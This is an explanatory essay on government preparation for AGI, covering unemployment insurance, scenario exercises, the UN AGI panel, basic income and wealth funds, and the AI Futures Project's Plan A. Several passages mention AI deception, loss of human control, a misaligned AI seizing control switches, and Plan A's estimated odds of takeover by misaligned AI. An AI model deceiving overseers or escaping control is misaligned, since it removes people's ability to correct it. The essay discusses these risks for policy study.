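The Labor Department would notice the job losses first. It publishes new claims for unemployment benefits every week and a jobs report every month, so the losses would be visible fairly quickly, although severance pay delays some claims and most freelancers can't make one. The cause would be harder to establish, because some companies would blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, while others would attribute cuts that AI had made possible to the economy. The cause matters because many jobs return after an ordinary recession, and jobs lost to AI might not. The AI Workforce Research Hub in the White House's Action Plan would be the obvious place to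 investigate it.

In the United States, no one has authority over the whole response to job losses from AI. States run unemployment insurance under federal rules, while the Labor Department oversees the state programs and funds retraining. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates, but companies may use the cheaper loans to buy more AI. Only Congress can provide large new sums. A contingency plan would at least name one official to coordinate these institutions.

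Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. A permanent federal programme adds 13 or 20 weeks where unemployment is high, but its compulsory trigger is met only when the people currently drawing regular state benefits reach 5% of insured workers. About 150 million jobs are insured, so five million new claimants would be 3.3%. Ordinary claims add a little over 1%, so an average state would fall short of the trigger. People who use up their 26 weeks are no longer counted, which makes the trigger harder to reach the longer they are out of work. States can adopt another trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, but many have not.

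At $500 a week, supporting five million people for another 26 weeks would cost $65 billion. The federal government could borrow that, but it would need a law authorizing the spending. The closest model is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave longer benefits and retraining to people who lost their jobs to imports. It never covered people who lost their jobs to automation, and it stopped taking new groups of workers in July 2022. Job losses would also reduce the government's tax revenue, since income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of what it collects.

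Congress can act quickly in an emergency, as it did in March 2020 when it passed extra unemployment benefits within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. But many states had computers too old to calculate a percentage of each person's former wage, and they couldn't replace them in time. Congress therefore gave every recipient the same extra $600 a week, and many people received more than they had earned at work.

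Sarma and colleagues would wait for evidence from the labour market before paying out support, but would start preparing earlier. They point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that follow workers between jobs take years of legislative and administrative work. If officials start this work only when layoffs begin, they will finish after the people they meant to help have run out of money.

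### Choosing with a regret table

A government facing this risk could wait and legislate if the losses come. It could prepare standby support by replacing the states' computers and passing a law that automatically extends benefits when office employment falls. Or it could start paying everyone a modest income now.

A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy for the future that actually arrives. The table gives costs in billions of dollars, counting both public spending and harm to workers, with the regret in brackets. All the figures are invented for illustration.

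| Policy | Little change | Gradual loss over ten years | Sharp fall within a year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 60 (30) | 400 (300) | 300 |
| Standby support | 10 (10) | 30 (0) | 120 (20) | **20** |
| Pay everyone now | 200 (200) | 150 (120) | 100 (0) | 200 |

Standby support has the smallest worst-case regret. It is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but in the other two it is not much worse than the best one.

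The calculation needs no probabilities, which makes it useful to people who can't agree on them, but it can mislead someone who has good estimates. Suppose gradual loss is impossible and a sharp fall has probability *p*. Waiting then costs 400*p* on average, and standby support costs 10 + 110*p*, so waiting is cheaper if *p* is below about 3.4%. An economist who is confident the risk is that small has a reasonable argument for waiting.

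The best choice also depends on whether the standby system would work. If the new computers failed and the sharp fall cost 350 instead of 120, the largest regret of standby support would rise to 250, and paying everyone now would be the better option. A government that chooses standby support therefore needs to test the system.

### Where the futures come from

A table like this can't help with a future that nobody thought to include. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, tried to choose its futures systematically. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its researchers listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then cut the list to nine by removing those that were mostly causes or consequences of others. They dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how capable AI agents become.

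The researchers treated each of the nine as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, then commented on drafts. The researchers had first assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, but after hearing the comments they added an ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff.

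The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each has two endings. In "Plateau", progress stalls and either people adapt comfortably to modest AI or freely available models cause a wave of cybercrime. In "Big AI", a few companies sell very useful agents and gain a great deal of power. The other three are "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Takeoff". Policymakers can take a proposed law through all ten endings and see where it stops working. (Scenario scrutiny, which a later section covers, instead tests a policy with one detailed story in which it succeeds.)

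The researchers deliberately gave no probabilities. They also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, saying that misuse was more relevant to policy, not that the alternative was unlikely. This is a fair way to choose exercises but a bad basis for forecasting, so the scenarios can't show whether one of the study's main takeaways, that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely," is true.

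The scenarios are also out of date. "Plateau" has AI progress stalling by late 2026, but the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November. Planners who use the set now should give the plateau a later date. Mengesha and colleagues recommend updating scenarios as a general rule, because the American planning scenarios from the 2000s were still shaping emergency preparations long after the threats had changed.

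### What governments have tried

In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full day of AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging scenarios, because they are becoming more plausible and may happen soon. According to the Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research network, the exercise concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. CIGI calls the findings preliminary. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, followed with four more scenarios. Like the earlier scenarios, they are meant to help question assumptions, not to predict the future.

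In June 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for the world in 2030. Mengesha and colleagues compared their own crisis scenarios with these and found that each crisis could happen in at least two of the five. They think the British scenarios describe the future well enough but leave out what the government would need to be able to do in it. Britain has a suitable process for working that out, which it used in 2026 to assess all 23 of its national capabilities for responding to emergencies. But nobody is responsible for identifying which capabilities AI would require.

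RAND has run the most exercises. According to Girven, its team had played nine crisis scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025, in sessions of about two hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants included senior government officials.

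*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which players' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials who define AGI differently could therefore give a president opposite advice on the same news, and it would be better for them to discover this in an exercise than in a real crisis.

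The European Union is at an earlier stage. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* urges the president of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" that would examine, among other questions, how Europe could gain from AGI while remaining sovereign. The Centre for Future Generations supports this recommendation because it believes AI could match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

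### What Glenn's panel asked the United Nations for

National planning can't do much about a system built in another country. In 2024 the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of the Assembly's former presidents, called for a panel on AGI. Jerome Glenn, who runs a futures research group called the Millennium Project, chaired the panel. The other eight members included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Lan Xue, a Chinese policy scholar. They served in a personal capacity, so their report was outside advice to the UN, although NDTV's headline attributed the warning to the UN itself.

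The panel published its report in May 2025 and submitted it to the president of the General Assembly. It defined AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks (Di Berardo, 2025, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*). The panel thought that such systems could appear before 2030 and urged governments to act at once. Its list of dangers resembled MacAskill and Moorhouse's but also included attacks on power grids and banks.

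The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI to consider four proposals. An observatory would follow research and give governments early warning. A certification system would check that AGI was secure and did what people intended. A framework convention, a treaty that sets common aims and leaves the details for later, would define levels of risk, limits that developers must not cross, and rules for sharing the benefits. Finally, the UN would study whether to create an AGI agency, perhaps one like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

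The observatory is the easiest of these to justify, because it would be useful on almost any timeline and no country would have to give up anything important. Certification is much harder, because inspectors would need access to companies' most valuable secrets and nobody yet has a reliable test of what an advanced system will do. The convention is harder still. Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, called for all this within three years, along with national licensing systems, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton: "This may be impossible… but we have to try".

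*Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), on the blog of the futurist David Wood, called the report well worth reading but was pessimistic that the General Assembly would ever give it enough attention.

In August 2026 the Millennium Project (2026) released *Future AI–AGI*, a 169-page study that develops the research behind the panel's work. It begins with the views of 55 AI experts on 22 questions. In the next stage, 335 people from 65 countries judged about 40 possible rules and five models of global governance (Millennium Project, *Future AI*, 2026). They did this through a Real-Time Delphi survey, in which participants can see one another's reasons and change their answers. The study ends with five scenarios for 2035, ranging from failure to success.

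The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* is a good record of what people who care about governing AGI would like to see, but weaker evidence that governments would agree to any of it. Each scenario has one named author, and these include Glenn, Wood and another member of the UN panel. Their views may well be right, but they are not independent support for the panel's proposals.

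### What the United Nations set up instead

The General Assembly has created two bodies for AI in general, neither of which can license, inspect or stop anything. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments and others. It was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the next meeting for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York.

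One reason for this design is that most countries had been left out of earlier efforts. According to UN Geneva (2025), a 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international AI initiatives, and only seven, all rich, belonged to every one. The new arrangements give all 193 UN members a say. Many of them are more concerned about getting access to AI than about restraining systems they have no prospect of building.

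Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, regretted that it had no working group on AGI. In a message that Glenn (2026) shared with the Council of Presidents in *Artificial General Intelligence*, Bengio wrote that most members worried much more about present harms, inequality, human rights and concentration of power. He met resistance to anything "more hypothetical" from ordinary academics as well as from members with links to industry. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of human control that might result.

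The panel went somewhat further in the end. One of its warnings, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026), is that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. A panel can therefore address some of the dangers of AGI without using the term, and may find it easier to agree that way. But a warning about control doesn't cover what governments should do if AI takes over most paid work, or how to share the income.

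An opinion piece in Fair Observer calls the scientific panel "a parade without a grand marshal" and argues that the UN should make AGI its main focus. Glenn would welcome that, but it would confirm the fear of many poorer countries that rich countries' concerns always come first. A working group on AGI within the existing panel, which Glenn has also proposed, would damage goodwill much less.

Great-power politics is the largest obstacle. The General Assembly's first two resolutions on AI, one from the United States and one from China, were about sustainable development and helping countries build their capacity to use AI. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes meetings in September 2025 at which the Security Council and the General Assembly heard calls for more international scrutiny. At the Security Council, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios,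 said the United States totally rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

The Secretary-General must call a special session if a majority of members, now 97, ask for it, so the United States can't veto one. In May 2026 Glenn was still looking for countries to make the request. A majority could probably set up an observatory, but certification would have little effect without the United States and China, which build nearly all the leading models. According to UN News, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

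## Economic plans: eleven policies appraised by the DeepMind Institute

The owners of those supercomputers may one day receive much of the income that workers earn now. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed two economists about AGI in June 2026, says the labour share, the part of the economy's income that goes to people as pay, is about 60%. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. Wages spread income widely because most people can work, whereas a minority owns most of the capital. If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply than a person, the labour share might fall towards zero, and people without savings would have no way to earn an income.

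Work also gives people power. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe an argument that democracy flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because industry brought workers together in cities and gave them reasons to learn to read, which helped them strike if the elite denied them political representation. Once robots do the work, owners lose nothing when people strike. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

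### Why wages might survive

In the early nineteenth century the economist David Ricardo came to fear that machines would put everyone out of work. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind and teaches at the University of Chicago, told Patel that machines did take over the work people were doing in 1820, but that Ricardo was wrong to think people would be left without jobs. The goods machines made became cheap, people spent the savings on services, and the services needed workers. Imas said that the share of Americans of prime working age with jobs was higher in 2026 than at any time except around 2000.

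The same thing could happen with AI, and this is the strongest economic reason to doubt that wages will disappear. Suppose a household spends $50 on things machines make and $50 on things it wants from people, such as teaching or care. Machine-made goods then become ten times cheaper. If the household buys four times as many of them, it spends only $20 on them and has $80 left for people. The labour share has gone up, although the machines are producing far more. (The numbers are invented.)

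Imas calls the second kind of spending the relational sector, where customers are paying partly for a human's involvement. It could be larger than it sounds. An AI might make a diagnosis and handle the doctor's paperwork, while patients still pay extra for a person to tell them the news. In an experiment, Imas and his colleagues asked people how much real money they would pay for an art print. When only one copy existed, people valued it much more if a human had made it. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, but the number of copies made no difference to what people would pay for an AI-made one. Buyers therefore seem to pay for a connection with the artist, though this probably matters more to people buying art than to people buying insurance.

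The other guest was Phil Trammell, the economist who suggested the harsher test of MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula. He thinks the optimistic story underestimates how many new things machines will make. A Mongolian in the distant past might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, yogurt and yurts, people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. In the example above, if new products lead the household to buy twenty times as many machine-made goods, it will spend the whole $100 on them.

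Trammell also pointed out that some rich people seem to want more capital however much they have. If they keep reinvesting while everyone else spends money on tutors and baristas, they will eventually own most of the wealth, and their demand for data centres will determine what the economy produces. He thinks labour's share will most likely shrink, but said it could also grow.

Imas admits that economists lack the data to settle this and have a terrible forecasting record. Even if he is right about the total, that may be little comfort to an individual worker. American telephone operators lost their jobs to automatic switching between about 1920 and 1940. They found other work, but it paid less.

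### Four ways to judge a policy

Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026 to debate what comes after AGI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), one of the institute's first essays, evaluates eleven policies for managing the disruption that advanced AI could cause. Imas and Julian Jacobs, an economist at the company, argue that societies already have the tools to shape what happens to their economies.

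The DeepMind Institute's appraisal uses four headings, which are useful for comparing almost any proposal of this kind. "Welfare and resilience" is about whether people would have enough to live on, including after a shock. "Agency and democratic empowerment" is about whether they would keep some control over their lives and their government. "Durability across scenarios" is about whether a policy would still work under different conditions, since one that works well at 8% unemployment may be useless at 80%. "Feasibility and implementation" is about whether a legislature would pass the policy and whether agencies such as the tax office could run it.

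A policy can do well under one heading and badly under another. Sending everyone a cheque would do a lot for welfare, and governments know how to do it, but people who live on the cheques would depend on whoever issues them. Giving everyone shares might leave them more independent, but it is slower and the shares could lose their value. Protecting existing jobs is popular and familiar, but if AI becomes much better than people at those jobs, the protection will become more expensive every year.

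Any ranking therefore depends on how much weight each heading gets. Suppose, using invented scores rather than Jacobs and Imas's, that cash gets 9 out of 10 for welfare and 3 for agency, while shares get 5 and 8. With equal weights, shares lead by 13 points to 12. If welfare counts double, cash ranks higher, by 21 to 18. Economists can help estimate the scores, but they have no special authority on the weights, which depend on what people want from their society.

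A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 policies on work, welfare and tax. It tests them under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy in which human labour has almost no value. The researchers used an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology" and favoured a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

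Automation helps apply the same standards to all 24 policies, which a tired committee might not do. It can't supply missing facts. Nobody has observed an economy without human labour, so any score for that case, from a person or a machine, rests on assumptions. The scores for mild disruption deserve more trust, because economists have long studied unemployment and taxes.

The essay's two authors work for a company that would profit from AGI and would pay some of the taxes under discussion. The DeepMind Institute describes its essays as "conversation starters" that reflect the authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". This disclaimer leaves the authors free to propose things Google might dislike, but it also means that Google has promised nothing, so the essay would fail the test of whether the company would act differently without it.

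### Paying people cash

A universal basic income pays everybody the same amount, whether or not they work. Its cost as a share of the economy is the payment times the population, divided by output. The United States has about 340 million people and produces about $32 trillion a year, so $1,000 a month for everyone, including children, would cost

$12,000 × 340 million ÷ $32 trillion = 12.75%

of output. That is about $4.1 trillion, or well over half of what the federal government currently spends on everything.

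The table shows the cost of several payments and the size of the fund needed to pay for each from a 4% annual return.

| Yearly payment per person | Total cost | Share of output now | Share if output doubles | Fund needed at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.34 trillion | 1.1% | 0.5% | $8.5 trillion |
| $6,000 | $2.04 trillion | 6.4% | 3.2% | $51 trillion |
| $12,000 | $4.08 trillion | 12.8% | 6.4% | $102 trillion |
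| $24,000 | $8.16 trillion | 25.5% | 12.8% | $204 trillion |

If AI doubled output, a $12,000 payment that looks extravagant today would cost only slightly more, as a share of the economy, than Social Security does now. Doubling takes 35 years at 2% annual growth and less than four at 20%. But the payment's share of the economy halves only if the payment stays fixed while output doubles. People living on it would be no poorer than before, but they would fall far behind the owners of the machines. If the payment grew with the economy, it would continue to cost 12.75% of output.

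The extra output may also not appear. If a company replaces a $100,000 worker with AI that costs $95,000, it saves $5,000, far too little to compensate the worker. If the AI costs $5,000, the company saves $95,000, which leaves plenty to share. Patel asked about the first case, which the researcher Molly Kinder has called the "messy middle". Trammell thought it possible but unlikely to last, because AI that can replace so many people will probably be much cheaper than they are.

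A negative income tax is a cheaper-looking relative of basic income. The government guarantees an amount G and reduces the payment by a fraction *t* of whatever the person earns:

payment = G − *t* × earnings

With a guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 50%, someone who earns nothing receives $12,000. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, for a total of $17,000. The payment stops at earnings of $24,000, and people who earn more than that pay tax as usual.

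A basic income of $12,000 with a 50% tax on the first $24,000 of earnings would leave each of these people with the same amount of money, but the government would have to collect and pay out far more. That is a political disadvantage of basic income, although the $4.1 trillion figure exaggerates the burden because many people would get their own taxes back.

The negative income tax also adjusts automatically to the amount of disruption, which is a good reason to prefer it when nobody knows how much work AI will take over. If five million people who had each been earning more than $24,000 lost all their earnings, the extra cost would be $60 billion a year, or 0.2% of output. For 100 million such people, it would be $1.2 trillion, or nearly 4%. If nobody could earn anything, everyone would receive the full guarantee, and the negative income tax would become a basic income.

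A negative income tax that withdraws 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned gives people less reason to work. Four American experiments between 1968 and 1982 found that recipients worked somewhat less. This matters while the economy needs their labour, but would matter less if AI could replace it.

Imas likes how quickly a negative income tax would take effect. He told Patel that everybody has insurance on the day it becomes law. In practice, the government also has to work out what people are earning. Americans report their income once a year, so if a paralegal lost her job in February 2028, the tax office might not learn of it until spring 2029. In 2021 the government began paying families a monthly tax credit within about four months of passing the law, but it had trouble reaching parents who did not file tax returns.

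Congress therefore needs three things before AGI: a way to pay people monthly, an up-to-date record of their earnings, and a list that includes people who don't pay income tax. A later Congress can set the amount by changing one number in the law.

Finding the money is harder, since a government that taxes wages will lose revenue just as more people need help. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. (A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes.) If Americans spent $1 trillion a year on AI and didn't cut back in response to the tax, a 10% surcharge would raise $100 billion, or $294 per person. Paying everyone $12,000 a year from the same surcharge would require about $41 trillion in AI spending, more than the whole US economy produces today. So a token tax could help pay for retraining fairly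 soon, but it could fund a basic income only in a transformed economy.

### Giving people capital

The alternative is to give people some of the capital that earns the income. Trammell and Ho arrange the proposals by how much control citizens would have. Under basic income, they have only their votes in elections. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares and distributes the dividends, so the state also has a shareholder's say in how companies behave. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares and can vote them directly.

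The US government already has something like a stake in American companies, because it taxes their reported profits at 21%. Trammell and Ho point out that real shares would pay dividends wherever a company does business, and would keep paying if it moved abroad.

The idea is encouraging, but to pay everyone $12,000 a year from a 4% return, a fund would need $102 trillion, more than half the net worth of all American households. If the government put in 3% of current output every year and reinvested the returns, the fund would take 42 years to reach that size. According to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half of the major AI companies, a stake worth $7 trillion. At a 4% return, even that would pay each American only $824 a year.

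It seems worth starting the fund at once, more as insurance than for compound interest. If the government buys $2 trillion of shares and AGI multiplies their value by ten, the fund could pay everyone about $2,350 a year when wages have fallen. If AGI never comes, the payment will be small, but people will still have their jobs. The government shouldn't expect a bargain, though, because share prices already reflect what investors think of AGI.

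Choosing the shares is difficult. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and some robotics company took over its business, and Imas agreed that this was the main risk of universal basic capital. Trammell would have the government levy a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, and use the money to buy shares and hand them out. He hoped that no populist proposal would instead seize a particular company just because it was well known. A fund that owned shares in every listed company would avoid the risk of picking the wrong laboratory, but would gain less if a few AI companies captured most of the profits.

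Free-market critics object to the whole approach. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) criticized OpenAI's proposals for a wealth fund and higher taxes on capital. It cited Cato Institute research that links higher taxes on company profits to less research and fewer patents, and argued that taxing capital gains discourages investment in start-ups. It also said that state and local pension plans, which governments manage too, are $1.48 trillion in debt. The concern about investment is serious because every redistribution plan needs wealth to redistribute. It applies most strongly to taxes that could fall on any new company, and less to taxes on profits that a company makes only because it has no real competitors.

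Cameron objects that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. Unlike a technology company, Norway's oil could not move to Ireland, and Norway invested the proceeds in thousands of companies worldwide. A government that owned half of OpenAI would have much less protection if the company failed. It would also regulate a business whose profits it needed, as Salvaggio feared when OpenAI proposed its own fund.

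Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to buy shares on people's behalf instead of giving them a basic income and letting them invest it if they want to, as some critics of redistribution would prefer. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership may keep a few owners from dominating politics. And a large fund can buy into private companies that ordinary investors can't.

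Russia set a discouraging precedent for the first reason in 1992, when it gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a few rich buyers ended up controlling the companies. Ownership of basic capital might become concentrated in the same way unless the law limited how much of it people could sell, but then they would own something they couldn't fully use.

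The ownership register, the limits on sales and the first purchases would have to come before AGI, because afterwards the shares might be too expensive to buy and their owners too powerful to tax. Congress could decide later how much of the return to pay out and whether citizens should vote their own shares.

### Keeping people necessary

A government could instead try to preserve work. The economics blog Noahpinion includes promoting human work among three principles meant to remain sound whatever AI does. The other two are abundance and a government stake in companies.

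A wage subsidy would most naturally start with work that people want other people to do. Adding $5 an hour to the pay of 20 million carers, teachers and similar workers, each working 1,800 hours a year, would cost the government $180 billion, or about 0.6% of output. This would be far cheaper than a basic income, because it would cover fewer people and employers would still pay most of their wages. It would also give them a job to go to, which a basic income would not.

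Nobody knows which jobs to subsidize, however. Imas says the government's main database of what each job involves is out of date and of poor quality. He would survey customers about how much more they would pay to keep a human involved in a service, and at which step. That research has to begin before AGI to be useful, and it costs almost nothing compared with the policies it would inform. The subsidies can wait until wages start to fall, because subsidizing these jobs too early would draw people out of other jobs that still need doing.

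The law already reserves some work for humans. A company can't replace its lawyers with software if only a licensed person may sign the documents, and only people can be judges or jurors. Trammell expects such rules to be temporary, because political systems that let AI do these jobs would probably outcompete the others. He also thinks it will become harder to fit humans in as AI improves, because one slow step can hold up a fast process. A company might therefore refuse a human's help even if it were free.

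A job does not always bring bargaining power, either. Dockworkers can make demands because ports stop when they strike. If carers whose wages came largely from the government went on strike, many families would suffer, but the data centres would keep running. Their bargaining position would be closer to that of someone on a basic income than the word "job" suggests.

Trammell and Ho's most extreme answer to this problem is for each citizen to own some valuable equipment and have a switch that could direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. A million angry people could then stop part of the economy, as strikers can now. Trammell and Ho know that this sounds cartoonish and that attaching destruction devices to power stations would be immensely risky. A hacker, a hostile country or a misaligned AI might well get to the switches first. The idea is more useful as a reminder that legal ownership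 gives people less power than the ability to turn something off.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about AI replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Their worry suggests a more ordinary kind of leverage. While humans still hold those posts, legislators could pass a law that keeps humans in them.

### Whoever pays can stop paying

Imas's biggest worry about basic income is political dependence. People can now earn income from their labour without asking the government. If they lose that ability, he told Patel, they are "at the mercy of the elected official for basic needs". He acknowledged that a negative income tax has the same weakness, since a new government could abolish it when nobody had a job to go back to.

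Trammell and Ho think this may be too gloomy. Rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly but also disabled people, and such support need not end. The example of the elderly is weaker than it looks, because pensioners vote in large numbers and the workers who pay for pensions expect to receive one themselves, whereas the owners of an automated economy would not expect to need a basic income. Support for disabled people is better evidence, since most taxpayers never claim it, but it is less generous than pensions.

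A public fund does not guarantee that its payments will continue. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor faced a budget crisis and cut the dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have given, and the state's highest court later ruled that he could. Alaskans owned no shares in the fund and relied on their government to keep paying the dividend.

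Private shares would be safer, because confiscating property usually causes more outrage and more lawsuits than trimming a benefit. But property rights also depend on courts and police. A government that wanted the money badly enough could leave everyone's shares alone and tax the dividends at 90%. So ownership makes it harder to withdraw people's income without making it impossible, and it works best where citizens can still remove the government. (*Plan A*, the scenario that the next section covers, includes a citizen's dividend and faces the same difficulty.)

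This is also the best economic argument for acting before AGI. Most voters are workers, and companies and governments still need their labour, which gives them the leverage to demand a tax, a fund or a constitutional right. If they wait until their labour is worthless, they will have to rely on the goodwill of companies and governments.

### Noticing in time

The case for waiting is that AI has had little visible effect on the economy so far. In June Imas said that any effect was very hard to see in the employment data analysed by Yale's Budget Lab. In October Imas still found the broader economy "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential increases in what AI agents could do. A government that imposed large new taxes now would incur a definite cost to prevent something that does not appear in the statistics.

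Amodei's June proposals match the response to the level of unemployment. At 10%, the priority would be better unemployment insurance, with extra support for the worst-hit industries. Basic income, wealth funds and shared ownership would come in only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. These triggers suit cash payments well but wealth funds very badly, because a fund that starts in the emergency will have nothing to pay out.

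Unemployment may also be the wrong measure to watch. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. He told Patel that one of the worst outcomes would be a slow drip, in which people kept finding work but for less pay, as the telephone operators did. A sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would be a national emergency, and Congress has shown that it can respond to those. Twenty years of slightly worse jobs would never trigger Amodei's tiers. A negative income tax would help people whose earnings fell below its limit, but not an accountant whose pay fell from $120,000 to $60,000.

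A trigger could use the labour share instead. If it fell from 60% to 55%, about $1.6 trillion a year would move from workers to owners, or $4,700 for every American, and the unemployment rate might not change. But economists disagree about whether the labour share has fallen over the past 30 years, because statisticians have changed how they calculate it. Congress would have to choose a definition before anyone knew whom it would favour.

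## A detailed plan and its critics: "AI 2040: Plan A"

Most of these economic policies would take years to set up. On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 90-page plan for gaining about ten years. It is written as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

Thomas Larsen led the work. His five co-authors include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. Their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast in which a race to superintelligence ends either in human extinction or with a few people holding power permanently. Plan A is what they think should happen instead. The group announced it as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

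The team doesn't expect governments to follow the plan. Five of the six authors put the chance between 3 and 15%, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). Kokotajlo told Axios for *First look* (2026) that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. The team does claim to predict what would happen if governments followed the plan.

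### Testing a plan by writing it out

The team wrote a story, following a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Supporters of a policy write a detailed, plausible account of it succeeding and see where they get stuck. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the team argued that many proposals for dealing with AGI fail this test.

Suppose somebody proposes a law under which an American company must stop training any model that fails a safety test, and its supporters write a scenario of what would happen next. A model fails in March and the company stops training it. By June its rivals have caught up, and the company says it has fixed the problem. The writers now have to decide who checks the repair, how long that takes, and what the president does in July when a Chinese company announces a better model. They may have no answers, and they might never have noticed this without writing out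 the events month by month.

The team thinks people rarely do this because it is uncomfortable. Anyone who does it to their own plan gives critics something to attack, and doing it to a rival's plan is a lot of work for little gain. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team invites people to write competing scenarios, including some for plans that would be worse than Plan A but easier to carry out.

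A plan can pass this test and still be very unlikely to work. If ten separate things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the plan has about an 11% chance of working, even though no single step looks far-fetched. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who first thought the plan needed too many unlikely things to happen. Hobbhahn then decided that the problem is very hard and that this is the best plan anyone has for it.

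The team also helped its plan by having America make only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, describes this setup in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a stress test can't simply assume the political change that the policy depends on. The team could answer that advice to the US government has to assume that the government takes it. That answer is fair for one president, but the story also needs Congress, the AI companies and the voters to go along with the plan through the elections of 2032 and 2036.

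### The other plans

The story's turning point comes in 2029, when the United States could choose any of five plans. Plan B, "Fight China", is to sabotage China's AI programme and use the time gained to work on safety. Under Plan C, "Burn the Lead", the leading AI company uses part of its lead to work on safety. Plan D is to keep racing, and Plan S is to shut down frontier development indefinitely.

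The table shows Lifland's estimates of how each plan would turn out if the United States tried it from early 2029, as Hamamoto reports them. C+ is a version of Plan C with domestic regulation. The last column shows the range of the authors' odds that each plan will actually happen.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
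|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is not at all confident in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The numbers are guesses by someone who helped write Plan A, so readers who trust them at all should trust the ranking more than the size of the differences. Although he prefers Plan A, he gives it a 28% chance of ending in an AI takeover.

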